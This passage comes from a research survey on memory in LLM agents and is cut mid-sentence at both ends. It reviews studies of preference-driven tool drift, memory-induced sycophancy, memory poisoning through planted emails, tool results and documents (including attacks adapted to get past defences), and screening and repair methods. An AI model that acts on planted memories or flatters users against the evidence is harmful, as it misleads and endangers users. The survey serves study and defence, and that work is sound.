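The agents' written reasoning gave some warning of harmful responses. Das and colleagues analysed 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5, tracking risks such as an unsupported claim or a private detail that had entered the agent's plan. The share of these risks still unresolved at the end of the trace was 27.8 per cent without updates and 46.6 per cent with them. A monitor that read the traces caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 88.9 per cent of the failures involving memory but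 only 54.8 per cent of those involving tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even though the tool's code is at fault.

### Preferences applied in the wrong place

A stored preference can influence an agent's actions even when no one has asked for anything harmful. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how personal traits affect the tool settings an agent chooses. In one of their 105 scenarios, the agent has a stored memory that the user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the validation mode to "quick", although the job calls for "comprehensive".

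The scenarios cover five traits: impatience, frugality, a taste for simplicity, tolerance of risk, and self-reliance. Each gives the agent no memories, neutral memories about the user's life, or memories that display the trait. A fixed rule then counts how many of the important settings have changed for the worse compared with the run without memory. If $D$ is the set of worsened settings and $P^*$ the set of all important ones, the degradation rate is

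$$r=\frac{|D|}{|P^*|}$$

Across eight models, the rate was between 0.38 and 0.83 with trait memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral ones, so memory alone cannot explain the drift. The effect persisted when three widely used memory systems extracted the traits from conversations. These systems often dropped the personal context, turning an anecdote about someone's reading habits into a general instruction to be quick.

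These rates describe a worst case, because a model had rewritten each scenario up to four times to maximise drift in GPT-5.2, sometimes reusing words from the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues replaced each scenario's memories with another's that involved the same trait but shared no words with the request or settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of its excess degradation and GPT-5.4 kept 41 per cent. The effect therefore persists without the shared words, but its size varies widely. Dabas and colleagues did not estimate how often it happens to ordinary users.

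They also scanned 6,062 real tools in a public registry and flagged 608 with settings that a trait might influence. When they tested a sample with the same scenario-rewriting method, they produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged tools. A builder can use this kind of scan to decide which settings to protect, for example by requiring explicit confirmation before the agent makes a private code repository public.

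### Preferences the agent remembers but ignores

The opposite failure is also common. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, gave 16 systems conversations that contained 1,000 preferences of fictional users, such as a pollen allergy. They tested each preference in two separate sessions, once by asking for the fact directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and once by setting a task in which it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic.

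The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3 per cent when it read the whole history and 54.6 per cent when it used the memory system Mem0. The systems acted least often on preferences about health and therapy, although ignoring these can do the most harm.

The scoring may understate how often the agents used what was in memory. A judge passed an answer only if it reflected the user's preference better than the same model's answer without memory, so an agent could fail because the memory-free answer already suited the user.

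The researchers examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 agent had recalled a preference but not acted on it, to find out why. Giving the model the original conversation excerpt fixed 31 per cent of them, so in those cases the search had failed to find the relevant text. Stating the preference outright fixed another 53 per cent. In the remaining 16 per cent, the model still did not act on the preference.

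In both studies, the agents often failed to judge whether a memory mattered to the task, and surface resemblance seems to have influenced them too much. For example, a note about novels and a list of settings both contain the word "quick", but a remark about sneezing in an old email does not resemble a request to plan a picnic. In an experiment by Dabas and colleagues, replacing the shared words with synonyms reduced the excess degradation from 0.33 to 0.24.

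This makes it hard to decide how to write memories down. Plain statements help the model act on an allergy, but the model can also apply a plainly stated preference for quick checks to work where it doesn't belong. The safer form is a plain statement with its context, such as "skims novels for pleasure" or "has a pollen allergy, relevant to outdoor plans".

Making the agent more cautious about memory doesn't solve the problem. Prompting GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 it had with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every trait memory from the scenarios, where nothing in the user's personal life was relevant to the work. But in 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant ones and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

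### Memory and flattery

Language models tend to agree with users even when doing so makes their answers less accurate, which researchers call *sycophancy*. With memory, a remark from months ago can have this effect on a question that doesn't mention it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested factual questions after conversations that contained a misleading belief or preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 per cent correctly without memory, 61.7 per cent with the full conversation in its context window, and between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent with seven memory systems. Much of the harm therefore came from the model having access to the user's view, regardless of how the software stored it.

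Storage made a much larger difference in the experiment in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users expressed a mistaken view in conversation, and a model later answered a question on the same subject. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one.

| What the model read | Science and medicine | Moral judgement |
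|---|---|---|
| Question only, asked again | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Zep memories | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| MemOS memories | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5 | 41.2 |

The full conversation contained the assistant's replies, including any corrections, while the memory systems mostly kept short statements of what the user believed. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted statements with summaries of what both sides had said, switching on moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent. The summaries were about as short as ordinary memories, so extra length does not explain the improvement. Accuracy on a separate test of recall also rose slightly, from 73.6 to 75.7 per cent. But the summaries had no mechanism for reconciling new information with old, so they might do worse over a long history.

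The results on the moral questions are harder to interpret than those on the scientific ones. The moral questions came from scenarios on which most people agree, but the model might have treated a stored moral view as a sign of how the user wanted it to answer. Some of the switching could then be misplaced personalisation rather than a change in the model's own judgement.

Memories from Mem0 also corrected the model in some cases where the user had been right and the model wrong, 87 per cent of them on moral questions and 38 per cent on scientific ones. Whether this kind of memory improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the user is right. GPT-5.2 by itself answered 95 per cent of the moral questions and 88 per cent of the scientific ones correctly. At the rates measured with a supportive assistant, the user would have to be right about 90 per cent of the time for Mem0 to improve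 the model's answers to moral questions, but only about 44 per cent of the time for scientific ones.

Some flattery occurs even without memory. In a control experiment in *PersistBench* (2026), five models failed about 30 per cent of sycophancy tests with their memories removed, and far more with them present. The 30 per cent figure could be too high, because the judge could see the removed memories and may have counted chance agreement with them as flattery.

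Asking an agent to reconsider can worsen its performance. Xiang and colleagues found that adding "Are you sure?" lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score by 10 to 28 points across four memory set-ups. For the agent that read the full conversation, a reminder to use memory only when appropriate raised the score by 31.6 points on tasks where it should have followed evidence over a user's preference. The same reminder lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the agent should have used the preference.

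### When memory makes conduct steadier

The tendency to follow stored examples can also protect an agent. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to agents' memories of harmless work. When the new records showed the agent completing the harmful tasks, the attack success rate kept rising. When they showed refusals, or a mixture of refusals and completions, the rate rose much less, but the agent also refused some harmless tasks and so completed fewer of them.

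In experiments by Bensal and colleagues, an assistant objected to a user's mistaken moral view. When the user held to the view, Mem0 memories later led the model to adopt it 42.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent when the user accepted the correction. An assistant that notices a mistaken belief could therefore ask the user whether the correction is right and store the answer.

The evidence that reminders of past mistakes help is weaker. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a company's add-on for coding agents that compares each request with descriptions of good habits and of mistakes the user has flagged, and warns the model if the request resembles one of those mistakes. In tests on six models, the warnings made the agents significantly better at resisting fabrication but had no significant effect on three other measures. With four independent measures, at least one would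 pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance about 19 per cent of the time, even if the warnings had no effect. The agents became slightly worse at refusing destructive commands, which Wang attributes to the warning describing the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

### Testing adaptation and drift together

A builder needs to test each stored preference with a pair of tasks, one that the preference should shape and one whose requirements it should not override, because an agent can pass every drift test by ignoring its memory and every personalisation test by applying every preference everywhere. For a user who likes brevity, the first task could be a personal email, which should be short, and the second a safety report, which should still contain every required detail. Neutral memories of similar length provide the comparison, as in the tool-drift study. The tests should also include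 harmful requests that the agent refused before it had any memory, and harmless requests that resemble them, to check whether memory makes the agent refuse too little or too much.

The number of probes matters because some failures are rare at first. If an agent passes ten probes out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Passing 60 out of 60 lowers that limit to about 5 per cent. The customer-service agent's sudden change is also a reason to run extra probes whenever an agent earns an unusually good rating for breaking a rule.

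## Planted and false memories

The customer-service agent in the previous section began granting unjustified refunds after one happened to earn a high rating. An attacker can cause this kind of change on purpose through *memory poisoning*, which means getting false or harmful content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. This is a form of path dependence in which the attacker chooses one item in the agent's history to change what the agent does on a later task. The agent may read that item only once, in an email, a file or a web page, but the effect can last long after the source is gone.

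In ordinary prompt injection, instructions hidden in something the agent reads take over the current session. They stop working when the session ends, unless the agent reads them again. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the content need not contain an instruction. Errors that an agent writes and reuses by itself, like the haversine workaround, spread by accident, whereas an attacker who poisons memory chooses both the content and the tasks it should affect.

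### One planted item over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Of these, 93 stay within one kind of work and last 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four kinds and last up to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences, but the agent starts with about 48 harmless conversations in memory.

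In each session, the software retrieves memories, the agent does one task in a fresh context window, and the memory system processes a record of the session. The researchers added planted content to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. The table shows GPT-5.6-Luna's results, in per cent, on the sequences with one kind of work.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Acted on at least once, share of sequences |
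|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta (core notes plus an archive) | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored at least a fragment of the planted content, so the differences between them arose mostly at retrieval. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the content word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out. A-MEM and Memora also had high rates of harmful action on three other models, where Graphiti had the lowest rate. The researchers compared whole systems that retrieve different amounts of text, so the results cannot show which design feature caused the differences.

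The agent with Letta acted on the planted content in fewer sequences than the agent with Graphiti, but in twice as many tasks. Assuming the affected sequences were of typical length, the Letta agent acted on it in about 90 per cent of later tasks in those sequences, compared with about 31 per cent for Graphiti. Letta's core notes are present in every session, which would explain this. The Letta agent was unaffected in five out of six sequences, so a tester who ran only one or two would probably see nothing wrong.

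The researchers also had a model revise the planted content to suit each memory system. The agents then acted on the revised content in 30 to 71 per cent of sequences, depending on the system. They did so only 4 to 26 per cent of the time in the session where they first read it, so a test that ended with that session would have missed much of the harm.

Planted content also spreads within memory, because when an agent acts on it, the record of that session may contain it too. Of the retrievals that contained the revised content, 37 to 63 per cent included a version written in a later session. Deleting the original record would leave those versions in place, just as deleting a bad lesson leaves the trajectories it shaped.

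In the mixed sequences, the effect faded for four of the systems, but the Letta agent still acted on the content in about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When Letta's memory already held the harmless conversations, the share of later tasks that retrieved the content fell from 55.7 to 7.9 per cent, and the agent never acted on it. The same item can therefore become a standing note in a new agent's memory and disappear in an older one's, which makes an agent's first sessions the most important to protect. Already holding other conversations is not a reliable defence, however, since the agent with Memora still acted on the content in 45 per cent of sequences, although in only 5 per cent of later tasks.

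### Agents that store and retrieve readily

Dash and colleagues compared two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, on 3,240 test cases, using GPT-OSS-120B for both. Hermes saves information readily and loads its memory into every session. OpenClaw saves less and reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

Hermes stored the planted content in 66.7 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3 per cent. Once stored, the content influenced a related request in a later session 64.7 per cent of the time with Hermes and 17.4 per cent with OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives the share of attacks that succeeded at both stages, about 43 per cent for Hermes and 5 per cent for OpenClaw. The difference in storage was largest for false facts presented as ordinary information, which Hermes stored 64.5 per cent of the time and OpenClaw 8.3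 per cent.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent on long tasks also make it easier to poison, but they measured only the effect on poisoning. MemoryDojo offers some evidence on whether those features help. After the long harmless histories, A-MEM and Memora retrieved planted content most often. They also answered 75 to 77 per cent of questions about those histories correctly, compared with 64 to 70 per cent for the others. But Graphiti, which retrieved planted content least often, completed the most tasks. Retrieving content more readily seems to have improved recall more than task completion.

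Results for commercial assistants vary widely. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with documents that led them to store something false about the user. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models, in per cent.

| Step | False preferences and beliefs | False memories meant to change an agent's actions |
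|---|---|---|
| Stored, when the model manages its own memory | 64–99.8 | 6.5–97 |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95 | 94–98 |
| Acted on, once retrieved | 42–85 | 60–89 |
| All steps, related request | 41–74 | 3–66 |
| All steps, unrelated request | 0–1 | 0–5 |

The 60 to 89 per cent highlighted in the paper's abstract applies only after a false memory has been stored and retrieved, so the rate for a whole attack is a better guide to risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest false memories, saving only 6.5 per cent of those meant to change an agent's actions. But when the researchers put such memories into its store, it acted on 60 per cent of those it retrieved for a related request. Its protection came mainly from refusing to save false memories, so it would be much more exposed to any that arrived by another route.

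The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that live products are vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed, because these attacks had already worked in the main tests.

### Plain falsehoods and records of origin

Most defences look for suspicious instructions, so they can miss false statements that contain none. In *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), adding plain false statements to an agent's memory cut its accuracy on 120 questions from 85.0 to 30.0 per cent, although they made up only 1.2 per cent of the memory. The attacker knew the questions in advance, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use. A screening step that catches 83 per cent of hidden instructions on a standard test rejected none of the 360 false statements. A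 better screen of this kind would not help much, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one, and identifying it requires evidence from outside the text.

A record of where each memory came from, called its *provenance*, gives the software other evidence to use. Aegis, the memory software that Karunanidhi tested and helps to develop, labels content from web pages, tools and other agents as untrusted. It ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes similarity and trust. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks one from the user only when its advantage in similarity is greater than

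$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

where $w_t$ is the weight on trust, $w_s$ is the weight on similarity, and 0.7 is the difference between the two memories' trust scores. The default weights put this threshold at 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, so the default barely affected them. Stronger weights raised the threshold to 0.54. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What was in memory | Trust ignored | Default weights | Strong weights |
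|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, the only untrusted content | 30.0 | 31.7 | 47.5 |
| False statements, plus much harmless untrusted content | 31.7 | – | 70.0 |
| No false statements, but the true answers were untrusted | 85.8 | – | 4.2 |

The strong weights helped in the second case partly because they also removed harmless content that had been distracting the model. In the third case, they removed every record the agent needed. Web research agents are often in this third situation, since most of what they learn comes from outside.

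Karunanidhi argues that no weight would work well and proposes limiting how much of the context window untrusted memories can fill. The paper doesn't test this limit. It also tests only two sets of weights, so intermediate weights might have stopped this attack, though not an attack whose statements matched the questions more closely.

*MemLineage* (2026) signs each memory record's origin and tracks which memories the model derived from others. It aims to keep useful memories while preventing any that trace back to an untrusted source from being used to authorise sensitive actions. Tracking these links should also cover the rewritten versions that appeared in MemoryDojo, which a label on the original record alone would miss.

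### Checks before storing and at retrieval

A builder can also have a model judge each memory before storing it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent planted emails and calendar invitations to five memory agents. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98 per cent of the planted content and acted on it about 60 per cent of the time. In the strictest version of the paper's defence, AM-Sentry, a model scores each candidate memory on seven points, such as its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the content has manipulated the first model.

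This let in an average of 15 per cent of the planted memories with three of the four models tested, but 77 per cent with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check at retrieval brought the rate of successful attacks below 12 per cent for the three models and to 20 per cent for Llama. The defence lowered the scores for the agents' answers by at most a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers did not know about the defence and might have done better if they had. A-MAC, an admission filter that judges only how useful a memory will be, let in 84 per cent of the planted memories.

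AM-Sentry leaves the decision to models. Another option is to ask the user, who can easily recognise a false claim about their own preferences but may know no more than the agent about a technical procedure.

A simpler defence is to tell the model not to save anything from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatically refined instruction of this kind, and none of the six models stored more than 6.2 per cent of the false preferences. When the attack was adapted to the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still stored none, but Kimi K2.6 stored 64.6 per cent. The models continued to save what users directly asked them to save. However, an agent that strictly obeyed the instruction would also fail to remember useful facts from documents.

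Detectors built for prompt injection give partial protection. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68 per cent of planted content and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless content. It caught 84 per cent of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation, but only 43 per cent of those without. If one item in a thousand is planted, this detector would raise about 15 false alarms for every planted item it catches, so most of the memories lost by deleting everything it flags would be harmless.

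Checking memories at several points can work much better than checking them only at retrieval. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that share memories. They counted an output as damaged if the agent had retrieved a planted memory and failed the task. On a test of choosing actions in phone apps, 21.6 per cent of outputs were damaged when the software checked memories only at retrieval. This fell to 0.1 per cent when the software also checked memories before they were stored, shared or reused by another agent. But on a test of attacks through tools, 56.1 per cent of one model's outputs were still damaged under this method, compared with 32.3 per cent under an ordinary injection detector.

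### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence usually runs when there is no attack. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on ordinary conversations and detected no loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Running all four together increased token use by 4.5 per cent.

The retrieval check still withheld memories that looked useful. It rejected only 2.2 per cent of memories, but it checked ten for every question, so it withheld at least one memory for 14.9 per cent of questions. A blind audit of 50 rejections found that the memory's content justified only two. Accuracy probably held up because other retrieved memories contained the answer or because the missing one was irrelevant. An agent that depends on a single record, such as a note of an allergy, would have no other memory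 containing that information.

The provenance check appeared to have no downside, but all the content came from users, so there was nothing for it to reject. Karunanidhi's test with untrusted answers is a much better guide to the downsides that excluding outside content can have.

Some defences barely reduce task performance or even improve it. Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard changed task success by between −1.5 and +7.0 points across five benchmarks and two models. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way of choosing memories that led the agent to adopt none of the planted ones. It also had the highest overall task score of the methods compared, although ordinary retrieval by similarity did slightly better on questions about time (0.925 against 0.901).

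### Whether outcome scores would expose a planted memory

Outcome scores can expose a planted memory only if it makes tasks fail. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) raises a memory's score when the recorded action succeeds, but an action can succeed even when the belief behind it is false. For example, if a planted memory leads an agent to send a confidential report to an attacker as well as to the right person, the task still counts as completed by most measures.

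MAPLE-Guard provides the best evidence that outcome scores can help. The software compared results with the right answers and lowered the scores of memories that agents had used in failed tasks. When the researchers froze these scores but kept the other checks, damaged outputs rose from 0.1 to 17.4 per cent. The attack in this test made agents choose the wrong action, which the benchmark counted as a failure, but few builders have such reliable feedback.

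Scoring memories by value did not protect the agent when the scores came from the agent itself. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimated a memory's value from how consistent the agent's answers were when it used the memory. Attacks succeeded about 79 per cent of the time when the software ranked memories by value and size alone, compared with 75 per cent when it kept everything. Adding penalties for doubtful origin and for poor fit with current work reduced the success rate to zero, and removing only the origin penalty returned it to 75 per cent. Attackers who could fake a memory's origin still succeeded up to 30 per cent of the time. The tests used small models with at most 7 billion parameters.

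Even if outcomes were recorded accurately, a memory that rarely does harm would take a long time to detect. Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 80 per cent of its tasks. A planted memory has no effect on 98 per cent of the tasks for which the software retrieves it, and always causes failure on the other 2 per cent. The memory's score settles at 78.4 per cent. It takes about 4,900 uses to distinguish that reliably from 80 per cent, and by then the memory has caused about 98 failures. Simsek showed that a memory can also gain credit from useful ones retrieved alongside it, which could hide even this small difference.

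Scoring sensitive tasks separately would help, because the harmless uses would no longer hide the harmful ones. A builder can also test for harm before it happens by running two copies of the agent, one with the memories from untrusted sources and one without, on test tasks that involve payments, passwords or messages to outsiders. The test should compare every action the copies take, including who receives their messages, since both may complete the task even if one also does something harmful.

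## Replacing outdated memories and undoing what was learned

After a builder finds a planted or outdated memory, the agent still has to stop acting on it. Whether it can stop determines whether its history influences it temporarily or permanently. The agents in PATH-Bench recovered from interfering experience only after researchers gave them helpful tasks, so an agent in ordinary use needs another way to correct its memory.

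### Facts that have changed

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested how agents handle a simple change to something settled in an earlier session. For example, a customer and an agent agree on the amount of a refund in one session and revise it in another, and later still the agent has to pay it. Other tasks involve IT settings and personal appointments. Without memory, agents succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, across three models and three kinds of work.

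| What the agent had in memory | Success on changed facts |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 100 |
| A summary that a model rewrote after each session | 80–100 |
| A list of facts in which new values replaced old ones | 70–100 |
| Past text retrieved by similarity of meaning | 30–95 |

Retrieval by similarity often returned the old and new amounts together, with nothing to show which was newer. Adding similarity retrieval to the list of facts made the agent less successful in all three kinds of work, because it brought back old values that the list had replaced.

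Retrieval was clearly worse on average than summaries, by 28 to 44 points depending on the model, when results were pooled over the three kinds of work. Mishra and Mishra also call retrieval unpredictable, because GPT-4.1 mini completed 45, 90 and 75 per cent of the customer-service tasks with three different random seeds. The evidence for this is weaker, because each score covers only about 20 tasks. With so few tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 70 per cent would show an average gap of about 17 points between the best and worst of three scores by chance alone. The average gap with retrieval was 16 points. The 45-point gap is hard to explain by chance alone, but it is the largest of nine. The benchmark also generates its simulated worlds from seeds, so the tasks themselves probably differed between runs.

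In the first round of tests, retrieval returned the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A human check suggests that the second number should be slightly higher, because the automatic count missed some values that the agent had reformatted. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75 per cent of the customer-service tasks with retrieval and all of them with either summaries or the list of facts.

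### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely tell an assistant which of its memories are out of date. A user who once asked for cycling gear for a daily commute may mention a broken leg months later without saying anything about the commute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios like this, with three test questions for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best system tested other than the paper's own.

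| Question | The later remark concerns the same fact | The later remark concerns a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92 | 69 |
| A request that assumes the old fact | 30 | 14 |
| An ordinary request that depends on the new situation | 71 | 55 |

The model had the whole conversation in its context window, so poor retrieval cannot explain these failures. It often identified a fact as out of date when asked directly, but then answered as if the same fact were still true when a request assumed it was. A builder who tests only with direct questions would miss most of these failures.

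Memory software often kept the old record alongside the new one. Chao and colleagues found that when new evidence arrived, a system called LightMem retrieved the old record 60.5 per cent of the time, but marked only 3.3 per cent of those old records as needing an update.

The prototype CUPMEM makes this decision when it stores new information. A model looks for older memories that the new information might affect, directly or indirectly, and marks them as active, stale or unresolved. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. The prototype scored 75 to 78 per cent on requests that assumed the old fact, but only 32 to 43 per cent on ordinary requests. Marking a memory as stale stops the agent from relying on it, but the agent must still work out what the new situation requires. CUPMEM's makers also designed the benchmark, so other tests might show a smaller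 gain.

Memory systems can also miss a necessary update when the user has told them how two facts are connected. In *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), a user might say that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a particular medicine, then later report the diagnosis. Six memory systems using GPT-4.1 mini gave the correct updated answer in such cases only 3 per cent of the time on average. When a change left a related fact unknown, they recognised the uncertainty 1 per cent of the time. When a user asked them to forget something, they stopped reporting it in 17 per cent of cases. An answer counted only if the system had also answered correctly before the change.

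Much of this failure came from the model. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 3 and 4 per cent on the first two tests when given the entire conversation. A prompt that led the model through the reasoning step by step raised the scores of one simple retrieval system to 34 and 41 per cent.

The largest improvement without such a prompt came from having Claude Opus 4.7 keep the memory in a single text file. It wrote down what each fact depended on and revised the dependent facts when a change arrived. Scores rose to 32 per cent for changed facts, 59 per cent for uncertain ones and 80 per cent for deletions, at about 70 times the cost. The same model barely helped two systems that split conversations into short facts, because those systems dropped the conditions. These results cover only 20 conversations, but they suggest storing each fact with the condition it depends on. The Redis note, for example, should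 include the database the project was using at the time.

### What remained after a reverted edit

An agent's instructions can also change, and a builder may later want to undo the change. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) gave an agent a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then edited the description to call the agent concise and decisive. The agent stored memories of conversations in which users rewarded quick answers. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

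A judge model rated the agent's answers to five workplace questions from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the edited character. The average was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 with the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the description was back to normal. The *hysteresis ratio* is the share of the change that remains after the reversal:

$$H=\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

A ratio of 0 would mean a full return to the original behaviour, and 1 would mean no return at all. Here, about two-thirds of the change remained. However, in the stored conversations, users said that their team hated long analysis and wanted few caveats. An agent that had kept its original description throughout might have become just as concise after reading them. Tallam did not test such an agent, so the result shows that memories can outweigh restored instructions, but not that they preserved the effect of the edit.

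A second experiment avoided this problem by using a fixed memory of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. It covered two small models, ten tasks and three seeds. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning was from that of the unedited agent's answer. The ratios were 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These ratios may be mostly noise. Tallam compared the unedited agent's answers only with themselves, which gives a distance of zero, but a second set of answers from the same agent would have differed from the first. If the typical distance between two such sets were 0.10, even a perfectly restored agent would get a ratio of about 0.5, because the edited GPT-4o mini agent with memory had a distance of 0.196.

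Tallam plans a larger study with two further controls. One restores the description and also clears the memory, so any remaining difference must be sampling noise. The other replaces the memories with meaningless text of the same length, which shows how much extra text alone affects the answers. Leftover memory is a convincing explanation only if the agent that keeps its memories differs from the original by more than both controls do.

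Clearing a frozen model's memory and restoring its original instructions returns it to its starting point. It then has the same probability of taking each action in a given situation as it did on its first day. Lock-in in such an agent is therefore reversible, as long as the provider has not changed the model and no notes remain elsewhere. But a reset also discards everything useful the agent has learned, so builders usually need a more selective remedy.

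### Keeping old versions

Overwriting a memory is simple and worked well in Mishra and Mishra's tests, but it destroys the old value, which the builder will need if the update turns out to be a mistake or an attack. Superseding the memory is safer. The software keeps the old record, marks the date it stopped being current, and leaves it out of ordinary searches. This does not satisfy a user who wants something forgotten, because the record still exists. Ding and colleagues point out that a permanent log conflicts with deletion in the same way.

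The good results from rewritten summaries may also not last. The linked tasks in those tests ran for only four to six sessions, while the lessons that Zhang and colleagues studied lost much of their value over hundreds of updates.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo et al., 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time it changes. The researchers had small models process a long series of conversations, then tested whether the models could answer questions as if the later conversations had never happened. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.1 per cent when the software restored an earlier snapshot, compared with 19.3 per cent when the model had the full history and an instruction to ignore the later part. Larger models might follow that instruction more reliably.

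When a user asked in plain language to undo a particular update, the software's first choice of snapshot was correct only 20.5 per cent of the time on these conversations. The software then deletes all versions later than the one it chose, so a wrong choice can permanently destroy good memories. A builder who uses snapshots should keep the later ones until someone has checked the restored agent.

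### Tracing what a bad memory affected

Restoring a snapshot from before an error also discards everything the agent has learned since. Deleting only the faulty record keeps the rest, but it can leave behind trajectories and lessons that the record influenced. The software in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows recorded links from a faulty memory to the claims, actions and later memories that depended on it. It deletes the faulty memory, keeps any conclusion that has another source, and redoes the steps needed for a correct answer.

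The test used GPT-4o on 150 shopping, travel and customer-service cases, with the faulty memories already identified for the repair software. After each successful repair, the agent answered the same question again using the repaired memory. The table's second column of figures is the product of the two published success rates, which gives the share of all cases in which the agent was right both times.

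| Repair | Right at once (%) | Right both times (%) | Good memories kept (%) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7 | 32.7 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0 | 19.3 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| Have a model choose what to redo | 77.3 | 67.9 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Follow links and redo only the necessary steps | 85.3 | 62.6 | 100 | 5.7 |
| Follow links and redo nearly everything | 84.0 | 78.0 | 100 | 24.0 |

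Selective repair, which follows links and redoes only the necessary steps, gave the most correct answers at first, but repairs were more durable when a model chose what to redo. The difference was mainly due to outdated memories, where 78.1 per cent of the cases fixed by selective repair failed again. Redoing nearly everything gave the most durable repairs, at about four times the cost of selective repair. Each method had only one run, so small differences between them are uncertain.

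The method was designed to delete derived memories, but it deleted none in the experiment, so the results provide little evidence about such deletion. Of the 143 derived memories the software considered, 141 had another source of support under its rules. Those rules are lenient because they keep a conclusion if one unaffected source supports even part of it. The method also needs a complete log of what the agent read, and someone must first identify the faulty memory.

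### Rebuilding from raw records

Lam and colleagues propose the Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which combines several of these remedies. It keeps an editable memory for daily use and a permanent log of raw events. New memories are rejected before they enter the editable store if they contradict a set of protected facts. Before the agent reads a memory, a filter checks whether the user may see it and whether it is fresh enough. The framework also periodically corrects the editable store against the log.

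The periodic correction is meant to limit drift. If each update adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $T$ updates can reach $T\epsilon$. Correcting the memory every $N$ updates keeps the accumulated error below about $N\epsilon$, plus any error the correction leaves behind. If a detail has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, as in the earlier example, restoring it from the log every 20 rewrites would keep the chance that it is present at about 67 per cent or more.

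This argument assumes that the correction works, but the agent can relearn a bad lesson from the log unless the builder first sets aside the sessions that the lesson influenced.

The freshness filter is less convincing. It gives each memory the weight

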